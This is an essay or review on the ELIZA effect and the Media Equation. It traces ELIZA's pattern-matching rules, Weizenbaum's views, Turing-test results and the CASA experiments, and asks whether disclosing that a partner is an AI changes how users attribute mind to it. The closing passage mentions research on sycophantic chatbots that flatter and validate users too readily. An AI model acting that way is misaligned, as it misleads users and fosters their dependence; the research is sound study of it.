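# The Media Equation and the ELIZA Effect: Why People See a Mind in Chatbots, and Whether Disclosure Changes It

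## The question and the terms it needs

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read more understanding or feeling into a program's output than the program's workings warrant. It is named after ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. The Media Equation is the thesis, proposed in the 1990s by the communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, that people respond to computers and other media as they respond to real people and places. Both are often cited in discussions of chatbots as evidence that people will see a mind in a talking machine even when they know it is a machine. Readers can easily conclude from this that telling users "this is an AI" will not change what they see. Some legislatures have begun to require such notices, so it matters whether that conclusion follows.

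In the spring of 2024, a 31-year-old man wrote that he felt relieved after turning to ChatGPT for emotional support. Although it was "just a computer program", it had given him "a sense of support and understanding". He was one of 270 adults whose accounts Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected for *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*. A 47-year-old man felt "cared for and listened to", though he remarked that he had not been talking to a human. A 22-year-old woman vented to ChatGPT when she felt depressed or suicidal and did not want to worry anyone she knew. Some participants came away grateful, but for others, knowing that ChatGPT was not human spoiled the experience. A 23-year-old woman felt "like a loser" for having opened up to something "not even sentient". Luo and colleagues recruited only people who had already used ChatGPT in this way more than once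 or twice, so the accounts show that people can feel understood by ChatGPT while knowing it is a program, but not how often this happens.

### Four outcomes

There are four questions to ask about a user like the 31-year-old man, and their answers may not agree. How does he behave towards the chatbot? Does he feel that someone on the other side understands and cares? Does the chatbot give him the impression of being conscious? And does he believe it is conscious?

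Social behaviour, meaning thanking, apologising, confiding and the other things people do with one another in conversation, is the easiest of these to observe because nobody has to question the user. It is also easy to misjudge. In a July 2025 poll of 1,807 British adults by Ipsos (2025), 67% said they always or sometimes use words such as "please" and "thank you" with assistants and chatbots. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the user's tone in 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The model rated 5.6% of them polite, 0.4% deferential and 81.5% blunt. Both results can be true up to a point, because Ipsos counted people and Shao and colleagues counted conversations, and somebody who says "please" in one chat out of ten is polite "sometimes". Still, courtesy seems to be much rarer in the logs than in people's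 accounts of themselves.

A "thank you" also doesn't show why the user typed it. In the same poll, 36% thought that polite wording makes a helpful answer more likely, and a person can be polite for that reason without believing that the machine minds rudeness. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026), a study of the energy that such messages consume, nevertheless introduces courtesy to chatbots as an example of the ELIZA effect. This infers what people believe about a chatbot from how they treat it, and much of the argument about disclosure depends on whether that inference is legitimate.

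Emotional presence is the user's sense that someone on the other side understands and cares. Researchers measure it with ratings of closeness, feeling heard or perceived empathy. The 31-year-old man reported it while knowing that his partner was a chatbot. So did a participant quoted in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, who "could tell it was a bot" but still felt that it was trying to be understanding. Another participant found "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying.

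The impression that something is conscious can outlast a considered judgement that it is not. In *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026) borrows a comparison from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, suggesting that the feeling of talking to a conscious being may work like a cognitive illusion that persists even in people who reject it. Two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after one has measured them and found them equal. If chatbots are like that, a user could consistently say that ChatGPT seems conscious but is not.

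The remaining outcome is belief that the AI is conscious. A survey publicised by the University of Waterloo asked 300 people in the United States whether they thought ChatGPT could have the capacity for consciousness. People can think a chatbot is conscious, or may be, even when they know without a label that it is an AI. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* recounts the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who declared in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious and went as far as seeking legal representation for it. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) reported that the biologist Richard Dawkins had suggested in a May 2026 op-ed that Claude may be conscious.

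What people say about consciousness is an imperfect guide to what they believe. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious" might express. A survey respondent may be giving the answer that seems expected, a member of a fan forum may be showing loyalty to the group, and a user may be playing along, as people do with cartoon characters. Someone else may adopt the claim as a working premise because they think wrongly treating a conscious being as a thing would be the worse mistake. The other attitudes are kinds of belief, with delusion at the far end. Peters adds that stated and unspoken attitudes can conflict. For example, a user may sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious but feel guilty after insulting one. Studies of consciousness attribution would not detect this guilt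 because they have so far relied on self-report.

Some surveys combine outcomes that should be measured separately. Zarinah Agnew of the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs an international series of polls on AI, describes a question that asked what had given people the impression that an AI "understood your emotions or seemed conscious". AI for Humanity's *Sigmund Droid* reports that 36.3% had felt one or the other. That figure would include both people who felt understood by an AI they considered mindless and people who thought they saw signs of a mind.

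*AI models as consciousness attributors* distinguishes the attributional question of whether, and on what basis, people ascribe consciousness to a system from the ontological question of whether they are right.

### Agency, experience and their neighbours

To attribute a mind to something is to take it to have mental states such as thoughts, intentions or feelings, whether or not it has them. People do this by degrees and along more than one dimension. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) provides the standard evidence. The researchers surveyed visitors to a website about thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one capacity, such as feeling pain, and the respondent rated which character had more of it in each of the 78 possible pairs. The researchers used 2,399 completed surveys to calculate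 each character's average on eighteen capacities. They then used factor analysis to look for groups of capacities whose scores rise and fall together across characters.

The capacities fell into two groups. *Experience*, the capacity to feel, included eleven capacities, among them hunger, fear, pain and joy, and accounted for 88% of the variation. For example, respondents judged which character was more capable of "experiencing physical or emotional pain". *Agency*, the capacity to plan and act, included seven, among them self-control, memory and thought, and accounted for another 8%. For this group, respondents judged, for example, which character was more capable of making plans and working towards a goal. Characters rated higher in agency were also seen as more deserving of punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience), while respondents were more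 reluctant to harm characters rated higher in experience (0.85, against 0.26 for agency).

People usually attribute some agency to machines, but little or no experience. A user who thinks that ChatGPT reasons about his problem has therefore attributed a mental capacity to it, but not feeling. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, make a similar distinction for chatbots between intelligence (reasoning, planning) and experience (emotions, consciousness).

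Consciousness loaded almost equally on the two dimensions, 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. Gray and colleagues had described it to respondents as being capable of "having experiences and being aware of things". Someone who calls a chatbot conscious may mean that it feels, or that it appears to know what is going on. Because respondents only compared characters with one another, the results rank Kismet against the frog and the baby but cannot show how many people thought the robot felt anything. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, object that the two dimensions may capture how people see the differences between beings, and that it is premature to conclude that people divide mental life itself into two parts. The two-dimension scheme is cruder, but it is still useful for comparing a chatbot with a person.

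Two further terms appear in nearly every experiment on chatbots. *Anthropomorphism* is the attribution of human characteristics, motives or emotions to something that is not human. *Social presence* is the sense of being with another social being. Jang, Lee and Song (2026) measured both in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, a study of 193 Korean students who went through a scripted session with an AI counsellor called Cure. The students rated Cure's anthropomorphism on scales such as "machine-like" to "human-like". Their ratings of social presence included whether they felt as if they were with a real person.

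These scales overlap more than their labels suggest. One of the anthropomorphism items runs from "unconscious" to "conscious", so it also measures whether Cure seemed conscious, and one of the social presence items is about whether Cure seemed to have real emotions, which is experience. Yet the scales can give different results. In one version of the session Cure only gave facts, in another it passed on a painful experience that someone else had told it about, and in a third it described such an experience, and the feelings that went with it, as its own. Averaged over Cure's two portraits, one of a woman and one of a faceless device, intimacy was higher in both versions with a painful story than in the factual one. Social presence was higher with the second-hand story than in the factual version, but returned to the factual version's level when the story was Cure's own. In a separate check,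 41 adults read all three scripts and rated Cure's capacity for experience lowest in the factual version, higher with the second-hand story, and highest when the story was its own. Apparently a chatbot can seem to have more feeling but less social presence, so a result on one scale should not be treated as a result on another.

### What disclosure can consist of

"Telling users" can mean at least four different things. An *identity label* is a statement, usually made before or during a conversation, that the partner is an AI. A *reminder* repeats that statement during use, for example every few hours. Both convey a fact that the 31-year-old man already knew.

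A *statement about inner life* goes further and denies that the AI has feelings or consciousness. When asked in March 2026 whether it was conscious, Google's Gemini 3 Flash replied, "I don't experience feelings, I don't have a subjective inner life". Comșa quotes this reply along with similar denials from other systems, and points out that it is odd to use "I" to deny that there is a self, so the wording may undermine the denial. Companies also issue such statements. Replika is a companion chatbot, meaning one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Its makers advertise it as an "empathetic friend" but, Peters notes, write on a help page that it is "not a sentient being". A user can easily see the advertisement and never read the help page.

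An *explanation* tells the user how the system works. Comșa drafts one for chatbots to give, explaining that training on vast amounts of text taught the system to write as a conscious person would, so its fluency is not a reliable sign of consciousness. The draft leaves open whether some AI could be conscious. This kind of explanation removes a reason for seeing a mind without asserting that there is none, and it might work on people who are not swayed by a label alone.

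### The inference and its rival

The argument from the older evidence to disclosure has three premises:

1. People apply social rules to machines that they know to be machines.
2. Applying such a rule involves attributing a mind to the machine.
3. What held for the computers of the 1990s holds for today's chatbots.

Conclusion: telling users that they face an AI will not reduce the mind they see in it.

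The idea is that a label only tells people they are dealing with a machine, and people in the older studies knew that and responded socially anyway. Support for the claim that people apply social rules to computers comes mainly from the "computers are social actors" (CASA) experiments, which grew into the Media Equation. The claim that people who follow these rules also attribute a mind to the computer is easier to challenge. Someone may type "please" from habit, or because it seems to get better answers, without attributing a mind to the computer. One reply is that the attribution is implicit, and Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources, allow that this may happen even when users explicitly know that the system is artificial. That may be so, but showing it requires evidence other than the politeness that the attribution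 is supposed to explain.

Machines' output has changed since the 1990s. LaMDA's, for example, included the statement that it felt "happy or sad at times". Such output could lead people to attribute a mind to a chatbot more strongly than they did to a desktop computer, and a disclosure label might affect those attributions differently.

Even if all three premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion, because knowledge that fails to abolish an attribution may still weaken it. Finding out requires comparing people who have the knowledge with people who lack it or have it less firmly in mind. The conclusion is also vague about which of the four outcomes it concerns. A commenter quoted in *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of YouTube discussions, wrote that after trauma it helps to know that the partner is not a human who might exploit or leave you, and that this lets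 one "experience emotional closeness". For such a person, a label could weaken the belief in a mind while increasing emotional presence.

The rival view is that attribution comes from ignorance or forgetting, so disclosure should reduce it. One clear label should be enough for users who do not know what they are talking to, while those who know but forget would need reminders. Vanessa Hadid, a psychology researcher in Montreal, warned of forgetting in comments reported by InternetUA's *ChatGPT спілкується як людина, але не думає* (2026), saying that a chatbot may answer so well that we forget nobody is behind the answer. The man of 31 is not a clear counterexample, because he called ChatGPT a computer program when he wrote about it afterwards, and what he had in mind during the conversation is unknown. The suspicion that something has gone wrong in the user's thinking is as old as chatbots.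 Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, watched people credit it with understanding and called this "powerful delusional thinking", a phrase that Peters quotes.

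## The ELIZA effect: what happened and what it shows

Weizenbaum wrote of delusional thinking in 1976. When he published *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), he had expected the program to stop impressing people once they knew how it worked, so he set out its rules in enough detail for a reader to follow a sentence through them by hand.

### How ELIZA produced its replies

ELIZA ran on a shared computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and users typed to it on a remote typewriter. The program took its keywords and phrases from a separate file, the script, so changing the script changed the kind of conversation. DOCTOR, the script that made ELIZA famous, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a patient's remarks back as questions.

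ELIZA read a sentence from left to right and looked up each word in the script. It replaced some words with others: "my" became "your", "me" became "you", and "you" became "I". Some words, including several of these pronouns, were keywords, which had rules for building a reply and could have a rank. If a sentence contained several keywords, ELIZA started with the highest-ranked one. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me". Without ranks, "I" would determine the reply because it comes first, and ELIZA might print "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum suggested giving "everybody" a higher rank, because people who say "everybody" or "always" usually have a particular person or event in mind. ELIZA would then reply with a question about whom the user was thinking of.

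The DOCTOR script ranks the words "computer" and "machine" highest. A user who objected that he was only talking to a computer would therefore get a reply such as "Do computers worry you", as if the objection were another topic for therapy.

Each keyword had one or more *decomposition patterns*, which divided a sentence into parts. Each pattern had several *reassembly rules*, which combined some of those parts with a stock phrase. Weizenbaum compared this to a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" and understands only "I am", but can still ask "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" by repeating the sounds he did not understand.

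The dialogue that Weizenbaum published includes the sentence "My mother takes care of me". With the script from his appendix, it goes through three steps:

1. **Scanning.** "My" is a keyword of rank 2, and the program replaces it with "your". "Me" becomes "you". "Mother" has a tag that marks it as a family word. The text is now "your mother takes care of you", and no other word outranks "my".
2. **Decomposition.** The first pattern under "my" is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0), where 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The pattern therefore fits any text in which "your" comes somewhere before a family word, and it divides this one into five parts:

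| Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | your | (empty) | mother | takes care of you |

3. **Reassembly.** This pattern has four reassembly rules, and the program uses them in turn. The user's previous sentence, about getting along with her mother, had already triggered "Tell me more about your family". Next on the list is WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY 5, where the 5 stands for the fifth part. ELIZA printed "Who else in your family takes care of you".

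The two remaining rules produced ELIZA's next replies about the family, "Your father" and "What else comes to mind when you think of your father". The program was going down a list of four phrases, though a reader of the dialogue may see a therapist who keeps returning to the patient's parents.

If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA usually printed a stock remark such as "Please go on". But whenever "my" was the top keyword, the program also made an extra reply from the sentence and stored it. If a later sentence had no keyword and a counter was in the right state, ELIZA printed the oldest stored reply. The published dialogue ends with one of these. The user typed only "Bullies", and ELIZA printed a question about whether that had anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend had made her come there, which she had mentioned near the beginning. The question looks like an insight into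 her life. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, pointed out that every other reply in the dialogue depended only on the sentence just before it, and that the reader supplied any further continuity.

Peter Millican, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that the template for the line about the boyfriend comes last of four in the script, although the dialogue seems to need it first. In a message on ELIZAGEN, a website on the program's history, he concluded that Weizenbaum had "cheated" to make the conversation more impressive. Weizenbaum had written that the program chose among these templates at random. If so, it could have produced the line by chance.

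In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who runs the website, and the archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of an early version of ELIZA among Weizenbaum's papers at MIT. As Hay explains in *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, the code shows that the choice depended on a number the program calculated from the last word of the user's sentence, so it was not random. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, then got the old code running on an emulation of the original computer. With the 1966 script, it reproduced the published dialogue except in two places, where this early version lacked functions that Weizenbaum describes in his paper. It did reproduce the line about the boyfriend, so Weizenbaum had no need to cheat.

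### What people did with it

ELIZA relied on instructions to its users as well as on its rules. Before first talking to DOCTOR, users were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and stay in that role throughout. Weizenbaum noted that the replies deteriorated remarkably quickly when someone left the role. He had chosen a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can seem ignorant without losing credibility. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum wrote that this assumption comes from the patient and helps him keep "his sense of being heard and understood".

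The best-known story about ELIZA comes from the same 1967 article. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time, asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine", he wrote. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He thought this showed how well the program maintained "the illusion of understanding".

Weizenbaum's story of his secretary sending him out of the room is a first-hand account, published soon after the event, and there is no reason to doubt that it happened. But it is limited evidence of what she believed, because he does not report what she typed or what she thought of the program, and he had nothing to compare her behaviour with. She might also have wanted him out of the room while she wrote a diary or a personal letter, since he was the person who could embarrass her. If she had the usual instructions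 to bring a personal problem, her wish for privacy needs no further explanation. The story suggests that she was prepared to type something private into a machine, which is a social behaviour of some interest, but it leaves open whether she felt understood and gives no sign that she believed ELIZA had a mind.

The 1966 paper mentions that some other subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum does not say how many, what he had told them beforehand or what eventually convinced them. They apparently thought a person was typing the replies, a mistake that can't be ascribed to the secretary. Someone who believes this will naturally assume there is a mind at the other end, without attributing one to a program.

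The psychiatrists' interest is harder still to interpret. In 1967 Weizenbaum reported that Kenneth Colby, a practising psychoanalyst, proposed to use conversational programs as therapy for real patients. Weizenbaum replied that psychotherapy was not his field and that technical problems would delay this for a very long time. Colby's proposal shows that he thought a program might help patients, but he could think so without supposing that it understood them, just as a doctor can recommend a self-help book.

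Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard valued ELIZA because it held one side of a conversation constant while they studied the other, according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024). They noted that its plausible conversation "often leads to dispute over the alleged intelligence of the computer", and they considered these disputes a distraction. But the disputes also show that some people were unimpressed by ELIZA.

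The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied how ELIZA's users worked to make sense of its replies and came away feeling they had had an authentic conversation, but he never published the research. In 2024 a team that included Shrager found printouts in Garfinkel's archive of conversations between ELIZA and the subjects of an experiment at Harvard. ELIZAGEN describes them as the only known examples of real people talking to the original program. The printouts may show how people behaved towards ELIZA, but we can't tell from the transcripts alone what those people believed about it.

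Most people who say they have talked to ELIZA used a copy. Shrager traces the copies mainly to two versions. One, written in the programming language Lisp, spread among AI researchers over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. A hobbyist magazine printed the other, a short version in BASIC, in 1977, and people retyped and adapted it hundreds of times. Later memories of "ELIZA" may therefore be of programs that had different rules and lacked Weizenbaum's instructions to users.

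### Weizenbaum's two views on explanation

Weizenbaum opens the 1966 paper with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". Once someone has explained a program in plain enough language, he writes, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum hoped to prompt this re-evaluation of ELIZA, and added that few programs had ever needed it more. Shrager takes this remark as a sign that Weizenbaum had already seen people confide in ELIZA.

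He had expressed much the same view in a short 1962 article about a program that played the board game gomoku. He wrote that an observer who begins to understand such a program often has "a feeling of having been fooled a little". He proposed measuring the programmer's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on.

This is the earliest form of the argument that disclosure works, but its claim is narrow. The claim is that explaining how a program works changes people's opinion of its intelligence, but only if they understand the explanation. Such an explanation tells them much more than that they are dealing with a machine. Weizenbaum did not ask whether people who had changed their minds in this way would still feel understood while typing to ELIZA.

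Weizenbaum also did not think the illusion would last indefinitely, even if no one explained the program to users. They would find excuses for an odd reply, but if they had to make too many, they might decide that the program was "not, after all, as smart" as they had thought. He came to think that such programs should reveal their misunderstandings instead of hiding them, and he described a successor, also named ELIZA, that did so. When a user asked for the area of a ball, it first checked whether it should treat the ball as a circle, and after a "no" it suggested a sphere. When it could not process a question, it printed "I didn't understand you". Such a program discloses its limits during the conversation, so it needs no separate notice.

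By 1976 Weizenbaum was alarmed by the reaction to ELIZA, which had moved him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason*, according to *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview in MIT's student newspaper. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, he was shocked that people wanted private conversations with the program, that therapists suggested automated therapy, and that people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding natural language. In the book's best-known sentence, which *The Creator Who Turned Against His Creation* reproduces, he admits that he had not realised what "extremely short exposures to a relatively simple computer program" could do to "quite normal people". He also recalls in the book that some users, mostly people who knew little about computers, kept insisting that ELIZA really understood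 them despite his explanations.

This may not contradict the 1966 paper, which is about observers who follow the explanation. People who knew little about computers may not have followed it. If so, explanations can work, but many users will not benefit from them. Alternatively, these users may have followed the explanation and felt understood anyway, in which case a clearer one would not have helped. Weizenbaum's recollections are not enough to tell which is true, because he didn't count these users or record what he told them. He would also have been much more likely to forget users who lost interest in the program after hearing the explanation.

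The word "delusional" raises a further disagreement, because a delusion is a belief that resists evidence. Shrager argues that the illusion depends on ordinary interpretation, the constant and mostly successful effort to work out what others mean. He notes that people often misinterpret things and usually correct the mistake easily if it matters. On his account, a good explanation should help most users, whereas on Weizenbaum's later account it should fail with many of them.

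In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum asked what role the initial instruction to a subject plays, and what a subject who "is told he is communicating with a machine" comes to believe about the machine from talking to it. An unpublished outline with his signature, found in the MIT archives in 2024, describes planned experiments on how people understand and misunderstand a conversational partner. Shrager believes that ELIZA was meant mainly as a platform for such research, but Weizenbaum never carried it out. Researchers have since tested the effect of explanations on users of modern chatbots, so the evidence on his question comes from machines very different from ELIZA.

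### Three meanings of one name

The name "ELIZA effect" is usually traced to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who published a chapter titled "The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers" in 1995. He was writing about the "uncritical publicity" for AI programs that seemed to rival Galileo and Kepler in insight, not about people who confide in chatbots. Moson's *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers* quotes the passage. One program, for example, supposedly made an analogy between heat flowing through a metal bar and water flowing through a pipe. Hofstadter objected that readers of such a description tacitly accept that the computer is dealing with the ideas of heat and water, although the program had no concepts at all. *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review* (Harkness, 2017) also quotes this passage, including an aside in which Hofstadter uses the phrase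 "makes an analogy" himself and complains that it is hard to avoid.

The aside suggests why Hofstadter called the effect ineradicable, since he knew exactly how little the program did and the misleading phrase still came to him. But a habit of speech is weak evidence of a belief, since even astronomers say that the sun rises. Hofstadter also argued from descriptions of programs and had no data on whether people keep overestimating a program after they learn how it works.

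Writers now use "ELIZA effect" to mean at least three things: overestimating what a program understands, which was Hofstadter's subject; feeling understood by it, which belongs to emotional presence; and believing that it is conscious. A text on Mind Matters uses the third sense when it warns a believer in chatbot consciousness of "the power of the Eliza effect on intelligent humans such as yourself". Its author complains that many intelligent people forget how much text language models have absorbed, including thousands of science fiction stories. This is close to Weizenbaum's 1966 view, because it implies that people would stop believing a chatbot is conscious if they remembered where its words come from.

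ELIZA's users provide good evidence for only part of the ELIZA effect. Some overestimated how much the program understood, either taking it for a person or thinking it had solved the problem of natural language. Some also felt understood, if Weizenbaum's recollections are accurate. But none of the early reports describes a user who knew that ELIZA was a program and believed it was conscious. The reports therefore don't show that people will see consciousness in a machine, even though that is also called the ELIZA effect.

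The standard example of that kind of belief is Blake Lemoine's conclusion in 2022 that LaMDA was conscious. He tested the model for his job at Google, so a label identifying it as an AI would have told him nothing. He also worked among people who could explain the system to him. Google reviewed his evidence, rejected his conclusion and later dismissed him. His case shows that somebody can know what a system is, have access to expert explanations and still believe that it is conscious. It does not show how common this is, and it became famous partly because his colleagues, who had much the same information, mostly disagreed with him. He also had more reason to believe than ELIZA's users did, because LaMDA made statements about its own feelings, while the closest DOCTOR came was a stock phrase such as "I am sorry to hear you are depressed".

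Researchers have also used ELIZA as a baseline in Turing tests, in which people chat by text and then judge whether their partner is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes a public online version with one partner per game. Interrogators took ELIZA for a human in 22% of its 171 games, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5 with its best prompt, 50% for GPT-4 with its best prompt, and 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) also reports 22% for ELIZA.

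In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each interrogator talked to a person and a program at the same time and tried to pick out the person. Interrogators mistook ELIZA for the person 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21% of the time. They chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA.

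The 22% and 23% figures do not measure the size of the ELIZA effect, because some of these verdicts must simply be errors. Jones and Bergen come close to treating them as such a measure when they compare each model with ELIZA to see how far the effect could account for the model's success. In the 2023 games, interrogators mistook real people for AI 34% of the time, so they were wrong about people more often than about ELIZA. In the 2025 version, ELIZA would also reach 23% if interrogators recognised the person in 54% of the games and guessed at random in the other 46%. Those whom ELIZA did fool thought they were talking to a human, like the subjects whom Weizenbaum found hard to convince otherwise. An identity label would have corrected them at once, so the tests are a poor guide to what people see in a machine they know to be one.

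Interrogators can judge ELIZA to be human for reasons unrelated to anything it printed. In one game from 2025 that Jones and Bergen reproduce, the interrogator picked ELIZA over a real person with 87% confidence and explained, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile," apparently referring to the person. The interrogators were also trying to identify the machine, whereas ELIZA's early users had agreed to play a patient, and some of the understanding they found in it probably came from that role.

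## The Media Equation experiments

ELIZA's first users had agreed to act as patients, and Weizenbaum had no comparison group. Reeves and Nass of Stanford University used the standard methods of experimental psychology to study social behaviour towards computers. Their participants were experienced computer users who came to the laboratory to learn facts or solve puzzles, and nobody asked them to play a part.

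### Replacing a person with a computer

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, describe their method as a recipe. Researchers start with a published finding about how people treat each other, for example that people like to be praised by others even when they haven't earned it. They replace one of the people in the finding with a computer, which gives the prediction that people will like computers that flatter them. They then run the original experiment with the same substitution, so that a computer takes the place of a human tutor, check whether the result matches the original, and draw lessons for designers and others. By 1996 Reeves and Nass counted 35 studies that had put media in the place of real people and places. Some were about television and film, and those about computers belong to the CASA line of research.

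This method limited the researchers' freedom to call whatever they saw "social", because other psychologists had already stated the rules and chosen the measures. But "equation" is too strong a word for what the method can show. The experiments mostly compared one computer with another and set the difference beside what psychologists had found among people. A match shows that a rule carries over to computers, but not that people follow it as strongly with a computer as with a person, because the experiments had no human partner for comparison.

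### The politeness experiment

People who ask how they have done usually hear kinder answers than a third party would. Reeves and Nass give the example of Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask crowds "How am I doing?" A pollster who asked about Koch would get less favourable answers, and those answers would vary more, because honest opinions differ more than polite ones. If people are polite to computers in the same way, they should rate a computer more highly when it asks about itself than when another computer asks about it, and their ratings should be closer together.

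Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber reported the politeness effect in a 1994 conference paper. *Are people polite to computers* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) describes two experiments with 30 participants each, and the figures usually quoted for the original study fit the first. The communication researcher Evelien Heyselaar later rebuilt the procedure from the published scripts and described it step by step in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023).

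The participants were Stanford undergraduates. The computer first displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on the first date, and after each one the student indicated how much they already knew. The students believed the computer was choosing from 1,000 facts to suit their answers, but they all received the same 20 in the same order. The cover story was meant to make them feel that they were interacting with the computer and not just reading from it.

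The students then took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions, one of which asked what percentage of Americans marry their high school prom date. The computer went through the answers one by one, telling every student that they had got the same eight right and praising its own performance. After a correct answer, for example, it stated that it had provided very useful facts for that question and that "this computer performed extremely well". The praise was meant to make the polite answer obvious, as if Koch had told the crowd he thought he was doing a great job before asking for their opinion.

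Finally, the students rated how well 12 adjectives described the tutoring and how well nine described the scoring. The adjectives included "competent", "friendly" and "warm". Ten students answered on the computer they had just used, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

The researchers had removed almost everything that might suggest a person. The computer had no face or voice, didn't use the student's name, called itself "this computer" and never "I", and printed nothing that implied a self or emotions. ELIZA's stock reply "I am sorry to hear you are depressed" would have broken these rules by using "I" and by implying emotion. The computer still used language, took turns and did a teacher's job.

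Students who answered on the same computer rated it 5.6 on average on an index that combined all 21 ratings, compared with 4.5 from those who answered on the other computer. Ratings on paper were also lower than those on the same computer. Answers varied less on the same computer too. The standard deviation of the ratings for an adjective, which measures their spread around the average, was 2.0 there and 2.5 on the other computer.

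The gap between 5.6 and 4.5 is very large for a psychology experiment, and the choice of computer accounted for about 36% of the variation in the index. But with ten people in a group, the true effect could easily be much smaller, and when Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 students, the difference disappeared. The evidence on spread is weaker than it looks because the analysis treated the 21 ratings as separate evidence, although the same 20 students supplied all of them. A single student in the other room who disliked the whole session could have widened the spread on most of the adjectives.

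The Stanford group found the effect more than once. In a version with 22 people described in the book, those who stayed at the same computer rated it higher on 20 of 22 adjectives. The group also repeated the experiment with computers that spoke. People were again more positive towards a computer that asked about itself, but Reeves and Nass found that voices made the interaction no more social than text had. They concluded that people need very little prompting to respond socially.

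After the experiment, Reeves and Nass explained their prediction to the participants, who all said confidently that they had not changed their evaluations to be polite to a computer and never would. None of the participants had guessed that the study was about politeness. Reeves and Nass had chosen people who used computers daily, many of whom wrote programs, because such people were the least likely to think that a computer has feelings to hurt.

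### Teammates, flattery, voices and favours

The politeness experiment measured only what people said about a computer. Researchers in the same group also studied whether people would change their minds or do extra work for a computer.

In *Can computers be teammates*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked 56 students to rank 12 items, including a flashlight, a pistol and a quart of water, by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert. Each student then discussed the items with a computer and ranked them again. The computer produced its own ranking by shifting the student's, moving the item in second place to fifth, for example. It therefore disagreed equally with every student, and it gave them all the same information about each item.

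Beforehand, the researchers told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team" and would work with the "blue computer", and told the others that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". Independently of this, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and told the others that the researchers would judge them on their own work alone.

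The team name had no detectable effect, but the shared evaluation affected all seven measures. Students who expected it felt more like part of a team with the computer and more similar to it. They considered themselves more cooperative and more open to its influence, thought its information better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, indicates the size of these effects. In this experiment, a value above about 4 is statistically significant. The values for the shared evaluation ranged from 4.92 for friendliness to 27.90 for cooperation, while those for the team name were all below 1.

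Later summaries sometimes confuse the two. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) cites the experiment as evidence that people viewed a computer more positively when it was labelled a teammate, but the label was the part that failed. The part that worked also has a less social explanation. Students who would share an evaluation with the computer had a practical reason to take its advice seriously, whatever they thought of it as a partner. That doesn't explain why they found its information friendlier, but friendliness was the weakest of the seven effects.

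In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested flattery, the recipe's own example, by having 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them feedback. One group received praise they believed was sincere, another received the same sort of praise but knew it was unrelated to their performance, and the third received neutral feedback. Compared with the neutral group, people who knew the praise was empty still felt better and thought better of their own work and of the computer. They responded much like those who thought the praise was sincere.

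Here the researchers did vary what people knew, and this seems to have made little difference. With about 14 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between sincere and empty praise. The participants also learned that the praise was uninformative, which differs from learning that it came from a machine. Flattery has since become a concern with chatbots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies models that agree with users and validate them too readily.

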